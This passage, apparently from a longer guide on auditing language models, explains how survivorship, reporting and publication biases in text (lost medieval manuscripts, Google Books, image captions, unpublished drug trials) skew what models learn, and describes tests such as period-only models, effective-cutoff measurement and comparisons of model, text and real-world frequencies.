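Cyc, a large hand-built database of common knowledge, once inferred that everyone born before 1900 was famous. Gordon and Van Durme cite a 1999 interview in which Cyc's creator, Douglas Lenat, explained that the database included only famous people from earlier times. This is survivorship bias, the distortion that comes from seeing only the cases that lasted. The same selection can also create false correlations, such as one between gender and birth date in biographies.

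Most people in the past left no writing of their own, many because they could not write. Those who could write seldom got into print, and failures were especially likely to go unrecorded. Written works often disappeared, though researchers can sometimes estimate how many. *Forgotten Books* (Kestemont, Karsdorp and colleagues, 2022) did this for medieval heroic and chivalric tales in six languages, using a method ecologists developed to estimate how many species a survey has missed.

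The method relies on how many works survive in only one or two manuscripts. If most known works survive in dozens of copies, few are likely to have vanished completely. If many survive in a single copy, many others have probably lost their last one. The Chao1 estimator turns this idea into a minimum for the number of lost works:

lost works ≥ f<sub>1</sub>² / (2f<sub>2</sub>),

where f<sub>1</sub> is the number of works known from one manuscript and f<sub>2</sub> the number known from two. (The full formula includes a small correction for sample size.) Kestemont and colleagues counted 799 surviving works, of which 326 were in one manuscript and 143 in two. The formula gives about 372 lost works, for an original total of about 1,170. Roughly 68% of the works therefore survive, with a 95% confidence interval of 63% to 74%. An extension of the method estimates that only 9% of the manuscripts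 survive, 3,648 out of about 40,600. Book historians working from medieval library catalogues had arrived at a similar figure, about 7%.

Survival rates differed enough between languages to change which tradition appears larger. The 128 surviving German works are almost twice the 69 English ones, but estimated survival rates of 79% for German and 39% for English imply that there were originally about 162 German works and 179 English ones. These totals are too close to show which tradition was larger, and both are minimum estimates. The surviving texts would give a predictor trained on them no direct evidence of the missing English works.

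Chao1 estimates how many works are missing, but not what they contained. If scribes copied pious tales more often than bawdy ones, the surviving collection would contain too large a share of pious tales, and Chao1 could not measure the excess. It also covers only written stories, not those that people only told aloud.

Printed books have their own selection problems. *Diachronic semantic change in language* puts the Google Books word-frequency corpus at around 6% of all books published over several centuries. Pechenick, Danforth and Dodds (2015), in *Characterizing the Google Books Corpus*, object to treating its word counts as a measure of culture. The corpus contains one copy of each book, so a bestseller counts no more than a book nobody bought, and one prolific author can noticeably raise the frequency of a phrase. Deduplication makes web corpora similar in this respect.

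The types of books also changed. Pechenick and colleagues found that capitalized "Figure" overtook "figure" in the 1960s, most likely because the corpus included more and more scientific texts with numbered figures. The total number of words also dipped during major wars. Pechenick and colleagues conclude that only the second version of the English fiction collection is largely unaffected by professional texts. The Corpus of Historical American English is an alternative with a fixed balance of genres in each decade, but that balance hides real changes in what people liked to read.

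Scanning introduces further errors. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) trained models on old texts transcribed by conventional optical character recognition (OCR) software. With the same computing power, these models reached only 30% of the performance of models trained on human transcriptions. Simple automatic cleaning raised this to about 70%. Newer transcription systems based on language models make fewer mistakes, but Levine and colleagues found that these systems tend to insert modern facts. Langlais and colleagues similarly warn that their correction model may rewrite badly damaged passages instead of restoring them.

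### Models trained only on old text

One way to keep out later writers is to train a model from scratch on text from before a cutoff date. Luo and colleagues compared several such models, including their own TypewriterLM, using 1,744 questions about events between 1700 and 2025. They asked each model whether it knew of an event and, if so, what it was and when it happened. The table gives the share of answers that showed knowledge of the event, even if the year was wrong.

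| Model | Parameters | Training text | Events before cutoff | Events after cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Talkie-1930 | 13 billion | English, to 1930 | 53.3% | 0.9% |
| TypewriterLM | 7.2 billion | English, 1700–1913 | 20.3% | 0.6% |
| GPT-1900 | 3.3 billion | English, to 1900 | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Mr. Chatterbox | 0.3 billion | Victorian British English | 1.2% | 0.1% |
| TimeCapsuleLLM | 1.2 billion | London English, 1800–1875 | 0.5% | 0.0% |

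Talkie was trained on 260 billion tokens and TypewriterLM on 54 billion. When Luo and colleagues also required the right year, Talkie's score for events before its cutoff fell to 34.5% and TypewriterLM's to 6.2%.

The last column measures leakage, meaning knowledge from after the cutoff. A low figure is reassuring only if the model can recall earlier events, because a model that has learned almost nothing has little to leak. Underwood and colleagues call training from scratch the only method guaranteed to be free of anachronism, but leaks in the newer models show that this holds only if every document is dated correctly. Luo and colleagues traced TypewriterLM's knowledge of the 1964 Civil Rights Act to a long-running series that the catalogue dated by its first volume. Talkie can give some details of the Second World War and the division of Germany. Levine and colleagues list wrong dates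 and later introductions or footnotes as possible causes of such leaks.

The questions reflect later judgement, because the events come from Wikipedia timelines and Luo and colleagues kept only the ones that a modern Gemini model could identify. A model trained on text up to 1913 may therefore lose marks for not knowing events that seemed minor at the time or went by another name. A fairer test would add events that newspapers of the period covered heavily and later historians ignored.

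Other projects cover different periods and languages. Economic historians trained the Ranke-4B family of models on 80 billion tokens, with data cutoffs between 1913 and 1946. Finance researchers have built models with a cutoff for each year from 2000 to 2024, so they can test forecasts from models that have not seen the outcome. *Lüshi-1840* (2026) describes a Classical Chinese model trained on 12,262 books. The collections were organised by category rather than date, so the developers used a language model to help date the books.

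Göttlich, Loibner and Voth, who developed Ranke-4B, describe the aim in *History LLMs* as giving the past a voice. The English models' training text comes mostly from people whose books reached large libraries. Harvard's collection supplies 97.7% of TypewriterLM's training tokens, with an emphasis on American publications. Proceedings from the Old Bailey, London's criminal court, preserve some speech of people who never wrote a book, but make up only 0.07% of the tokens.

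Post-training narrows the range further. Levine and colleagues taught Talkie to converse using etiquette manuals, letter-writing guides, cookbooks and similar works, then had Claude models rate its answers and chat with it. They acknowledge that this made its behaviour less authentic, and an earlier version wrote in lists after this training. TypewriterLM's developers were stricter, limiting each example answer to words from the historical passage it was based on, plus a few function words. But even that model's opinions would be a poor estimate of what most people thought in 1913.

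### Testing a general model for period bias

Most users will work with a general model, and they can start by asking it factual questions of similar difficulty about each period. The questions should cover several regions, because both historians and web authors have written more about the West. In *Large Language Models' Expert-Level Global History Knowledge Benchmark (HiST-LLM)*, Hauser, Kondor and colleagues present a test of this kind with 36,000 data points on 600 past societies.

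Good answers about a period do not show that a model can imitate its writing. Luo and colleagues measured how well Llama 3.1, a modern model, predicted short descriptions of events from different decades. It did about equally well for every decade, as one would expect if later writers had described them all in similar language. The researchers then took multiple-choice questions about everyday activities and had Claude rewrite them in the style of the 1800s. Accuracy fell from 66% to 54% for the modern Qwen3-4B and from 48% to 41% for GPT-2 XL, but rose from 36% to 40% for TypewriterLM. Because Claude was only imitating old prose, a test using real letters and diaries would be more convincing.

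A simple check for anachronisms is to ask the model for, say, fifty letters from 1850, list the objects, phrases and attitudes in them, and look up when each first appeared in dated sources. A "train" in Lüshi-1840's output went away once its developers had dated its training books properly. Anachronistic attitudes are harder to catch than anachronistic objects because no dictionary lists when they began. Readers who know the period can help by trying to tell the model's letters from real ones. Underwood and colleagues found that people could still do this with a model fine-tuned on period text.

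A user can also put the same questions to a general model and a period-only one. If the two disagree about what people in 1900 expected from the next decade, the general model may be relying on hindsight. But the period-only model may just be weaker, since it is usually trained on less text, with more scanning errors. To separate these explanations, Levine and colleagues trained a modern twin of Talkie on FineWeb, with the same architecture and amount of computing power. The twin scored higher on standard tests, but removing questions that would have made no sense in 1930 roughly halved the gap. Others can download both models from talkie-lm's *talkie 13b* page and run this comparison on their own questions.

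### The last months before a cutoff

Coverage is also thin just before a model's training cutoff, because people go on writing about an event for years. If they wrote about every event at a steady rate for five years and then stopped, an event from five years before the cutoff would have sixty months of text, while one from the month before would have only one month. In practice, attention fades faster, so the gap is usually smaller. But the missing text includes corrections, court verdicts and official statistics, so the model has to rely on first reports.

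Old facts can also outnumber new ones. During Barack Obama's presidency, Gordon and Van Durme noted that text still contained many statements that George Bush was president.

In *Dated Data*, Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024) distinguish the cutoff a developer reports from the effective cutoff, the date of the version of a source that best matches what the model learned. To find the effective cutoff, they collected monthly versions of 5,000 frequently edited Wikipedia articles from 2016 to 2023 and measured which month's text each model predicted best.

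The RedPajama models best matched Wikipedia from mid-2019, although their training data included a copy from March 2023. More than 80% of the Wikipedia articles in that data were versions from before 2023, many of them from web crawls. Deduplication missed them because the versions differed slightly. Models trained on the Pile, another open corpus, closely matched their reported Wikipedia date of March 2020 because the developers deliberately included that copy three times. When other developers removed the repeats, the effective cutoff moved earlier.

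A model can have a different effective cutoff for each source. *New York Times* articles seldom change after publication, and the tested models were worse at predicting those published from early 2020 onward, when the web crawls used for training ended. These models are now old, but the method works on any model whose output probabilities are available, and it gave consistent results with as few as 100 articles. For other models, a user can ask factual questions about each month before the reported cutoff and see where accuracy starts to fall.

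## Testing whether a model confuses frequent mention with frequent occurrence

Even a corpus with accurate dates and language labels can mislead a model about what is common, because people rarely write what their readers already know. Grice called the rule behind this habit the maxim of quantity. If a writer mentions that a man has two legs, readers will wonder why the legs matter.

### What people mention

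Gordon and Van Durme add that people also want to be interesting. They offer five hypotheses about what gets into text:

1. The more people expect something, the less likely they are to make it the point of a sentence. They write "a blue pencil" more readily than "a yellow pencil".
2. People report what they value even when it is unsurprising. News of a forest fire covers the homes destroyed but seldom the chipmunks killed.
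3. People leave out trivial facts, however unusual, such as a scratch on someone's left bicep.
4. The bias varies by genre. Sports pages over-report matches, and other publications over-report other things.
5. Some knowledge hardly ever appears in text because people are born with it or learn it before they can talk, such as that an object cannot be in two places at once.

Their counts come from the same trillion words of web text as the crash mentions discussed earlier.

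| More frequent phrase | Count | Less frequent phrase | Count | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| murdered | 2,843,529 | breathed | 725,034 | 3.9 |
| was late | 368,922 | was on time | 23,997 | 15 |
| won the race | 66,011 | lost the race | 10,430 | 6.3 |
| my (his, her, your) eye(s) | 18,455,030 | my (his, her, your) spleen | 47,216 | 391 |

Word choice explains only part of the first gap. Adding "inhaled" and "exhaled" brings breathing to about 1.9 million mentions, still well below murder. Mention counts can also rank two things correctly but overrepresent the rarer one. "Brown hair" appears only about 1.6 times as often as "red hair", a much smaller ratio than among real people.

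Psychologists have found that even when parents talk to young children, who are still learning what is typical, they mention atypical features of objects more than typical ones. But a child can learn the usual colour of carrots by looking at them, while a model trained only on text has to work it out from what people write.

### How to set up the test

To find out whether a model has taken frequency of mention for frequency of occurrence, a user needs three sets of numbers:

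1. How often each outcome happens, from official counts, measurements or people's direct observation.
2. How often each outcome appears in the training corpus, or in similar text if the corpus is secret.
3. What the model gives, elicited in several ways. A user can compare the probabilities of different endings to a neutral sentence, count outcomes in a few hundred sampled stories, and ask directly how often each thing happens.

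It also helps to ask the model how often people write about each outcome. *On Fact and Frequency* (2025) found that rewording false statements to express uncertainty changed three models' fact-checking verdicts about a quarter of the time. The researchers also asked each model to rate, from 0 to 100, how often people make statements of that type. These ratings helped predict the changes in verdict, so a model's estimate of what people commonly say may affect its verdicts on what is true.

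Since report rates multiply the odds of an outcome, it is natural to compare the three sets on a logarithmic scale. Let w be the odds of one outcome against another in the world, t the odds in text and m the odds the model gives. Then

share of reporting bias kept = (ln m − ln w) / (ln t − ln w).

A result of 0 means the model matches the world, 1 means it matches the text, and anything above 1 means it amplifies the text's bias. The measure is unreliable when the text nearly matches the world, because the denominator is then close to zero.

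### Breathing and being murdered

Shwartz and Choi ran an early version of this test on twenty actions and events in *Do Neural Language Models Overcome Reporting Bias?* (2020). They used published US statistics to estimate how often each occurs in a lifetime, then compared these estimates with web text and three small models: BERT and RoBERTa, which fill in missing words, and GPT-2, which continues a text. The models had to complete sentences such as "The person is". The table gives the odds of being murdered relative to breathing, calculated from the published frequencies.

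| Source | Murdered : breathing | Share of bias kept |
|---|---|---|
| Real life | 1 : 151 billion | 0% |
| Web text | 8.5 : 1 | 100% |
| BERT | 2.5 : 1 | 96% |
| GPT-2 | 4.6 : 1 | 98% |
| RoBERTa | 9.7 : 1 | 100% |

Shwartz and Choi concluded that the models learned some facts that people seldom state but overestimated very rare events, often by more than the text did. They scored each source by its KL divergence from the real frequencies, which is zero for a perfect match. The web text scored 2.94, RoBERTa 3.08, and BERT and GPT-2 both 3.77. The individual figures are more mixed. Thinking, breathing and blinking make up 89% of the real total, and BERT gave each of them roughly two to six times the share that the text did, even though it scored worse overall.

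Sentence completion is also a harsh test because it can penalize a model for predicting text well. Someone who writes "The person is" usually has something worth reporting, so a good predictor should rate "being arrested" as a likelier continuation than "breathing". Even a small current chat model would presumably answer correctly if asked which of the two happens more often.

The real-world figures need checking too. Shwartz and Choi give about 0.03 arrests per person over a lifetime, but that is the FBI's annual rate. The lifetime figure would be about 2.5. The error is negligible when comparing arrests with the 660 million breaths in a lifetime, but it makes arrests look much rarer than divorces, which they put at one per lifetime.

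### When the ground truth comes from text

Shwartz and Choi also tested colours, taking the ground truth for this test from Wikipedia. They collected about 1.2 million sentences in which a colour describes a noun, hid the colour and trained the models to predict it. This training raised the larger BERT's accuracy on 10,000 other sentences from 56% to 70%.

But the most common colour for bananas in those sentences was green. After the extra training, the larger RoBERTa ranked green first for bananas, while the larger BERT ranked it second and left yellow out of its top three. The test would have penalised a model for learning that bananas are usually yellow. Shwartz and Choi acknowledge that their "truth" is biased towards the unusual.

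*Visual Commonsense in Pretrained Unimodal and Multimodal Models* found that Wikipedia text was a worse guide than labelled photographs to the colours people associate with objects. Colours taken from Wikipedia had an average rank correlation of 0.33 with people's judgements, compared with 0.64 for colours taken from the photographs. For objects with one typical colour, the top colour in Wikipedia matched people's choice 36% of the time, and the top colour in the photographs matched it 80% of the time. Wikipedia's top colour for penguins was blue, because one species is called the blue penguin. The photographs had problems too, since most of the "mice" in them were computer mice.

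### What colour is a banana?

*The World of an Octopus* avoided this problem by having crowd workers rate how often each of 521 common objects appears in each of eleven colours. Every batch included spinach, and the researchers rejected work that did not rate it as mostly green.

They then tested 14 text-only models with several wordings and kept each model's best result for each object. Even with this advantage, the best models' colour rankings correlated at about 0.63 with phrase counts from Google Books and only 0.40 to 0.43 with people's judgements. In those books, "green banana" appears more than four times as often as "yellow banana".

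Liu and colleagues tested much larger models on the same objects, using prompts such as "It is known that most bananas have the color". When the prompt included five worked examples, the largest versions of GPT-3 and Google's PaLM got 82% and 81% right on objects with one typical colour. Choosing the colour with the most mentions in books would have scored 44%. They analysed ten of PaLM's errors and found only one clear mistake (red picnic baskets). The others involved ambiguous questions or quirks of the dataset.

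The examples in the prompt mattered as well as the model's size. The table gives PaLM's average correlations across all 521 objects.

| Parameters | Examples in prompt | Correlation with people | Correlation with book counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | none | 0.35 | 0.62 |
| 8 billion | five | 0.53 | 0.62 |
| 540 billion | none | 0.46 | 0.66 |
| 540 billion | five | 0.66 | 0.60 |

Without examples, even the largest PaLM matched the books more closely than it matched people. The examples may have made it clearer that the question was about typical objects. An auditor who tried only one style of prompt could have concluded that the model was closer to the books or closer to people, depending on whether the prompt included examples.

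Book counts are also an imperfect stand-in for the training text. They capture colour words written right next to the object's name, but Liu and colleagues note that larger models may have learned from longer passages that state the typical colour.

### Learning what nobody asserts

A model can learn a fact that nobody bothers to state if people take it for granted when saying something else. For example, "Both my legs hurt" reports pain but presupposes that the speaker has two legs. To predict such sentences well, a model has to assign "both" a much higher probability than "all three" before "my legs", and so it learns how many legs people have.

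Gordon and Van Durme list other constructions that reveal what people expect. "I dropped the glass, but it didn't break" implies that dropped glasses often break. "I hadn't slept in days" implies that people normally sleep at least once a day. "The tree had no branches" is worth writing only because trees usually have them.

Such sentences are better evidence of what is normal than of how often it happens. The sentence about the glass fits a breakage rate of 40% as well as one of 90%. Writers also choose which expectations to mention. Gordon and Van Durme point out that a "plane that crashed" still appears far more often than a "plane that landed".

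Early models made limited use of these clues. Shwartz and Choi gave several of them multiple-choice questions about causes and effects, such as whether a girl who found a bug in her cereal lost her appetite or poured milk into the bowl. They scored each answer by the probability the model assigned to sentences linking it to the event. Adding sentences such as "Yet, somehow she did not lose her appetite" usually lowered accuracy, apparently because the models gave too little weight to "not".

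In *Probing Neural Language Models for Human Tacit Assumptions*, Weir, Poliak and Van Durme tested models directly on assumptions that people share, using prompts based on people's answers in a psychology study. Shwartz and Choi report that the models did reasonably well, and were better at facts such as "a bear is an animal" than at how things look, which people mention less often.

### Impossible events and unlikely ones

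To judge how often events happen, a model must distinguish likely events from unlikely ones, which is harder than ruling out impossible ones. *Event knowledge in large language models* compared the probabilities that five models, released between 2018 and 2023, gave to pairs of sentences. The models gave the possible event a higher probability than the impossible one in 93% to 98% of pairs such as "The teacher bought the laptop" and "The laptop bought the teacher". They gave the likely event a higher probability than the unlikely one in only 74% to 84% of pairs such as a nanny tutoring a boy and a boy tutoring a nanny. People's ratings favoured the likely event in 95% of these pairs. Larger models did better but did not close the gap.

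The high scores on impossible events depended partly on easy comparisons. Michaelov, Estacio and colleagues (2025), in *Not quite Sherlock Holmes*, tested 35 base models on harder pairs. In one pair, a car was given a parking ticket "by the explorer", which is odd but possible, or "by the brake", which is impossible but related to cars. No model did better than chance on such pairs, and some did worse. In a separate family of models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters, neither size nor further training raised accuracy above chance.

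Michaelov and colleagues infer that models rely partly on whether a word is related to its context. More frequent words also had an advantage, whichever sentence they appeared in. The English test had only 154 pairs. All of them involved lifeless things doing what only a living being can do, so other kinds of impossibility could give different results.

A model may encode the difference without showing it in sentence probabilities. In *Is This Just Fantasy?*, Lepori, Hu and colleagues (2025) recorded models' internal states as they processed matched pairs of sentences, such as one describing a probable event and one describing an impossible event. They averaged the differences between the paired states to get a direction that could sort new pairs. In models with at least two billion parameters, this method matched or beat sentence probabilities for every pair of categories. It kept its advantage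 on deliberately misleading sentences.

Sentence probabilities reflect more than the likelihood of events. *Shades of Zero* (2025) found that people give almost the same near-zero likelihood to impossible events and inconceivable ones, though they can tell the two apart. For example, baking a cake inside a freezer is impossible, and baking one "inside a sigh" is inconceivable. If a model gives the sentence about the sigh a lower probability, the difference doesn't reflect how often the two events happen.

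### Familiar answers in newer models

These event studies used models from 2024 or earlier. No published study appears to repeat the action, colour and event tests on the leading models of 2026, so anyone who relies on one of those models should rerun the tests. The comparison with US surveys by Plečko and colleagues, discussed earlier, covers more recent models but measures errors from all sources together.

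The direction of a model's errors can help distinguish reporting bias from ignorance. *Popular but Wrong* (2025) found that, on factual questions, models were more accurate when the subject of the question and the correct answer often appeared together in text. When the models were wrong, they tended to name something more familiar than the correct answer. Reporting bias is a likely cause if a model's errors about frequency also lean towards whatever people write about most, and a less likely one if the errors go in both directions equally.

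Post-training could add a preference for familiar words. Developers often use a reward model, which scores a chatbot's answers during training. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025) had ten reward models score single-word answers to questions about the "best", "greatest" and "worst" things. More frequent English words tended to score higher in all ten models for "best" and in seven for "worst". Part of this pattern came from a preference for positive words, which are also more common. After the researchers adjusted for that, the pattern remained in only two models for "best" but appeared in eight for "worst". Single-word answers are unlike a chatbot's usual answers, so the effect on a finished chatbot is unknown.

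### What captions leave out

Captioned images give the clearest evidence that more data of the same kind may not help. Someone who captions a photo of a cat and a dog seldom says which is on the left, because mentioning it would suggest it mattered. People also don't write that a ball in mid-air will come down or that a picture contains no parrots.

Kamath and colleagues measured these omissions in LAION, the collection of two billion web captions. They searched for keywords and checked 100 matches of each kind by hand to exclude phrases such as "right of way". Spatial relations and negation each appeared in about 0.1% of captions, before-and-after relations in 0.2%, and counts in 1.7%, compared with 3.2% for the word "black" alone.

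They tested models on all four skills with multiple-choice questions and similar tasks. People got everything right, and the ten models trained on open data scored 54 percentage points lower on average. Six of those ten were versions of CLIP, which matches pictures to captions and did little better than chance on spatial relations. The best model, a version of Molmo, averaged 73%. The people who wrote its captions had been asked to include the number and position of objects. All ten models did worst on negation, where even Molmo scored only 41%.

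Adding more captions helped little, but changing the instructions to caption writers changed what they wrote. The table shows the percentage of captions for the same 100 photographs that included each kind of detail.

| Instructions | Position | Number | Negation | Before or after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Describe the picture (COCO) | 8 | 23 | 2 | 2 |
| Include numbers and positions (PixMo) | 21 | 43 | 12 | 1 |
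| Include all four kinds of detail | 14 | 39 | 52 | 44 |

People mostly supplied what the instructions asked for. Requiring longer captions brought more of the details they already tended to give, but not the missing ones. Captions written by a language model need the same care, since the model learned to describe things from people. The evidence that better captions produce better models is still limited, since the only training experiment is the small counting experiment described earlier.

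These results are consistent with the success of large models on colour. Kamath and colleagues explain that colour words are common and mean much the same thing across objects, so a model that has learned "black" from shoes can apply it to horses. "Before a game" and "before an exam" look nothing alike, so a model learns less about one from seeing the other.

The tasks also differ. Liu and colleagues asked for a general fact, that bananas are usually yellow, which many other sentences imply. A model can't work out from general facts whether the mug in a particular photo is to the left of the plate. It has to learn what "left of" looks like, and it can't learn that from captions that never mention position.

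The models also differed in size. None of the ten open models had more than 13 billion parameters, while the best colour results came from PaLM with 540 billion and GPT-3 with 175 billion. Kamath and colleagues accept that their trends might not hold at much larger scales. For now, it is reasonable to expect larger models to do better on facts that text implies but seldom states, and to improve much less where the evidence is missing altogether.

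### People described by what is unusual

Writers also leave out whatever they consider normal about people. Suppose that 800 of a city's 1,000 lawyers are white, and that local writers mention the race of 1% of the white lawyers and 10% of the others. They then mention the race of 8 white lawyers and 20 others, so white lawyers make up 80% of the profession but 29% of the lawyers whose race is mentioned.

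Södahl Bladsjö and Muñoz Sánchez (2025) created MARB, a dataset for testing whether language models over-report whatever departs from a norm. They argue that most research misses this tendency because it treats bias as stereotyping. For example, a model could describe disabled people without any stereotype and still mention their disability every time, even when it isn't relevant.

Unstated norms can also mislead tests for social bias. A common method swaps one group label for another in a template sentence and compares the model's responses. Kohankhaki, Tian and colleagues (2024), in *Reevaluating Bias Detection in Language Models*, found that models in such tests classified text associated with White people as negative unusually often. They suggest that this is an artefact, because writers usually leave whiteness unstated and a template that states it therefore does not resemble the training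 text. When writers do mention it, the subject may well be racial conflict, which would make the surrounding text more negative.

An auditor can check for this by adding a version of each sentence that omits the group label. If "the white lawyer" gets a much more negative score than "the lawyer", the model may be reacting to the unusual label rather than to white people. The auditor could instead suggest the group through a name or setting, although names also hint at age and class.

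The auditor could compare the probabilities of different racial labels before the word "lawyer", then ask the model what share of the city's lawyers are white. If "white" gets 29% of the probability among those labels but the model answers 80% to the question, it has learned both how people write about lawyers and who the lawyers are. Only the 80% is usable as an estimate of the profession's make-up, and the model's stories about lawyers may still follow the 29%.

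## Allowing for unpublished results and forgotten failures

Scientists also leave out what they expect to bore their readers, which for many includes experiments that found nothing. Publication bias is the greater chance that a striking or positive result will reach print. In 1979 the psychologist Robert Rosenthal called it the file drawer problem. *Prying Open the File Drawer* (Sparks, 2009) recounts his worst case, in which journals are filled with the 5% of studies that find an effect by chance. The many effects a text predictor learned about from those journals would all be spurious.

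### Where null results disappear

A result can vanish because researchers never write it up or submit it, because no journal accepts it, or because nobody cites it. Measuring the loss requires a list of every study, published or not. Franco, Malhotra and Simonovits (2014), in *Publication Bias in the Social Sciences*, used the archive of TESS, a US programme that runs survey experiments on representative samples for researchers who win a competition. They traced 221 experiments from 2002 to 2012, emailing the researchers about those they could not find.

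Of the experiments, 41% strongly supported their hypotheses, 22% had null results, and the rest were mixed. About 60% of the strong results were published, compared with 20% of the null ones, so the ratio of report rates was three to one. Strong results outnumbered null ones by about 1.9 to one in the full set and 5.6 to one in print.

Most of the loss came at the first stage, because researchers never wrote up 65% of the null results. Among studies that were written up, Franco and colleagues found no significant link between the strength of the result and publication. Of 26 researchers who explained by email why they had not written up a null result, 15 thought it had no chance of publication and nine had turned to other projects. Two eventually published papers that supported their original hypotheses, using smaller and less representative samples.

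The three-to-one ratio counts each study once. In a training corpus, a well-known finding also turns up in textbooks, news stories and the introductions of later papers, so the ratio of mentions is probably higher.

### What a perfect reader would believe about antidepressants

Drug companies must register with the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) every trial they intend to use to support an application, and must analyse it as they planned. Turner, Matthews, Rosenthal and colleagues (2008), in *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy*, compared the agency's files on 74 trials of 12 antidepressants with the journal articles.

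| FDA's judgement | Trials | Published as positive | Published as not positive | Unpublished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | 0 | 1 |
| Questionable | 12 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Negative | 24 | 5 | 3 | 16 |

Someone who read and remembered every article would count 48 successes in 51 trials, or 94%, and would put the odds of success in a similar trial at 16 to one. Based on the FDA's files, the odds are about even. Missing trials explain only half of the difference. If the articles on those 51 trials had matched the FDA's judgments, the success rate would have been 73%. The rest of the difference comes from 11 articles that presented a trial as positive when the FDA had not. Nine of them left out the disappointing result on the trial's primary outcome.

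The reader would correctly conclude that the drugs worked better than a placebo but would overestimate how much better. The average effect was 0.41 standard deviations in the articles and 0.31 in the FDA's data. In the FDA's data for the published trials alone, it was 0.37, so omitting the unpublished trials added about 0.06 and the way the articles reported results added about 0.04. The overestimate ranged from 11% to 69% for individual drugs, so the reader might also rank them wrongly.

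*Dead Science Walking* (2026), a paper about AI systems that do research, defines a "null result gap" as the share of published hypotheses that are presented as successful minus the share of published hypotheses that hold up. By the FDA's judgements, the gap for antidepressants is 11 trials in 51, or 22 percentage points. But the definition covers only published hypotheses. Measured against the success rate in all 74 trials, including the unpublished ones, the gap is 43 points, which is a better guide to how far off a reader's forecast of a new trial would be.

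A model that has also learned from the article by Turner and colleagues might give the right success rate when asked, but still report success in nearly every trial abstract it writes.

### Drugs and companies that failed

Even the FDA figure is too optimistic for new treatments. The agency eventually approved all 12 drugs in the study, so the 51% leaves out trials of antidepressants that companies abandoned.

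Companies pose the same problem. Founders of successful firms give interviews and write memoirs, while a small firm that fails may leave only a website that soon goes offline. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 start-ups succeed, and that people write an average of 50 accounts of each success and two of each failure. Then 5,000 of the 6,800 accounts, or 74%, describe a success, although only 10% of the start-ups succeeded. Spectacular collapses attract plenty of coverage, so the failures people write about will also be unusual. Official business registers are a better source for the base rate because they record closures whether or not anyone writes about them.

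Clinical trials provide a direct test of whether a model accounts for unpublished failures, because public registries list trials before anyone knows the outcome. *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (2026) proposes giving models the starting details of 200 to 500 completed trials from the registry ClinicalTrials.gov and asking for each one's probability of success. Comparing a model's average probability with the share of trials that succeeded, using trials that ended after its training cutoff, would be a better check than the first measure the paper lists, the area under the ROC curve. That measure would not answer the question because it shows only how well a model ranks successes above failures, and it would stay the same if the model added 20 percentage points to every probability.

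### Models are good at predicting the direction of results

In *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results*, Luo, Rechardt and colleagues (2024) built BrainBench, a test made from abstracts published in the *Journal of Neuroscience* in 2023. Experts altered the findings in 200 abstracts, for example by changing "decreases" to "increases", and left the background and methods alone. The researchers counted a model as correct if it scored the original as less surprising than the altered one. Fifteen models averaged 81.4% accuracy, compared with 63.4% for 171 neuroscientists. Base models did better than their chat versions.

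Memorisation does not seem to explain the scores. The models did no better on abstracts from early 2023 than on later ones, and a small model trained from scratch on neuroscience papers, none of them in the test, also beat the experts. But the correct answer was always what the journal had published, so a model that had learned the journal's preference for certain findings would score higher. The test also had no questions about how large an effect was or whether there was one at all.

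Other fields show similar accuracy. *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models* (Chen, Hu and Lu, 2025) reports 78% accuracy on 276 experiments from the economics literature, with lower accuracy on subjects such as ethnicity and social norms. In *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results*, Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o play the participants in three foreign-policy experiments. The treatment moved the model's group decisions in the same direction as people's in five of six comparisons. The human results were published in 2022, so they could have been in GPT-4o's training data.

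Agreement with published findings is a doubtful goal. *Only about half of social science findings held up when retested* (Dolan, 2026) reports on a large replication project whose success rates were similar across economics, education, business, sociology and political science. A model that agreed with every published finding would often agree with results that other researchers could not reproduce. Such results may partly explain why simulated participants in *Using Large Language Models to Create AI Personas for Replication* (2024) reproduced large published effects more often than small ones.

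### Predicted effects are often too large

*Large Language Models Can Predict the Results of Social Science Experiments* (Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) covers 70 preregistered US survey experiments with 469 effects and 119,330 participants. The researchers asked GPT-4 how different Americans would answer in each condition and used the difference in its answers between conditions as the predicted effect. The predictions correlated strongly with the real effects and were about as accurate as the pooled forecasts of human participants. The correlation stayed high for studies that were not yet public at the model's training cutoff, so GPT-4 was not just recalling results.

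However, the predicted effects were systematically too large, by a factor of about two according to Steve Bickley of Queensland University of Technology. A high correlation doesn't rule this out, because doubling every prediction leaves the correlation unchanged. On 15 megastudies (large experiments that each test many treatments), the correlations were lower but still comparable to those of experts' pooled predictions.

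Newer models exaggerate less in a different kind of test. In *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, Vivalt (2026) gave models the registered plans of economics experiments and asked them to predict the effects directly. The main sample has 1,459 questions from 36 papers whose results first appeared in 2026, and each model answered only questions about results released after its cutoff. GPT-6 Astra's median error on 862 of the questions was 0.053 standard deviations. Its mean squared error was 0.021, compared with 0.040 for always predicting no effect.

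The fitted slopes between forecasts and results were 0.86 for Astra and Claude Opus 4.8 and 0.90 for Claude Fable 5. If the line passes through zero, a forecast of 0.20 would correspond to an actual effect of about 0.17 or 0.18. Most of the models' 80% ranges were also well calibrated, containing the result 75% to 83% of the time. The exception was the oldest model, GPT-5.1, at 65%.

The two studies differ in their models, subjects and methods, so the improvement has no single clear cause. Models asked directly for effect sizes do not always give modest answers. In *Automated Social Science* (2024), a model predicted effects that averaged 13.2 times those in experiments on simulated people. Both numbers came from models, so the gap shows that a model's forecasts can conflict with its own simulated behaviour. It does not measure how far either was from the behaviour of real people.

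### Null results are the weak point

Vivalt's results cover only effects that somebody reported. Of the 14,103 possible questions drawn from the plans, only 5,307 could be matched to a result in a paper. Many of the others probably went unmatched for innocent reasons, such as a subgroup that the researchers never analysed. But if economists drop disappointing outcomes as the antidepressant researchers did, nulls make up a larger share of the unmatched questions than of the matched ones. Experiments that never led to a paper are missing altogether.

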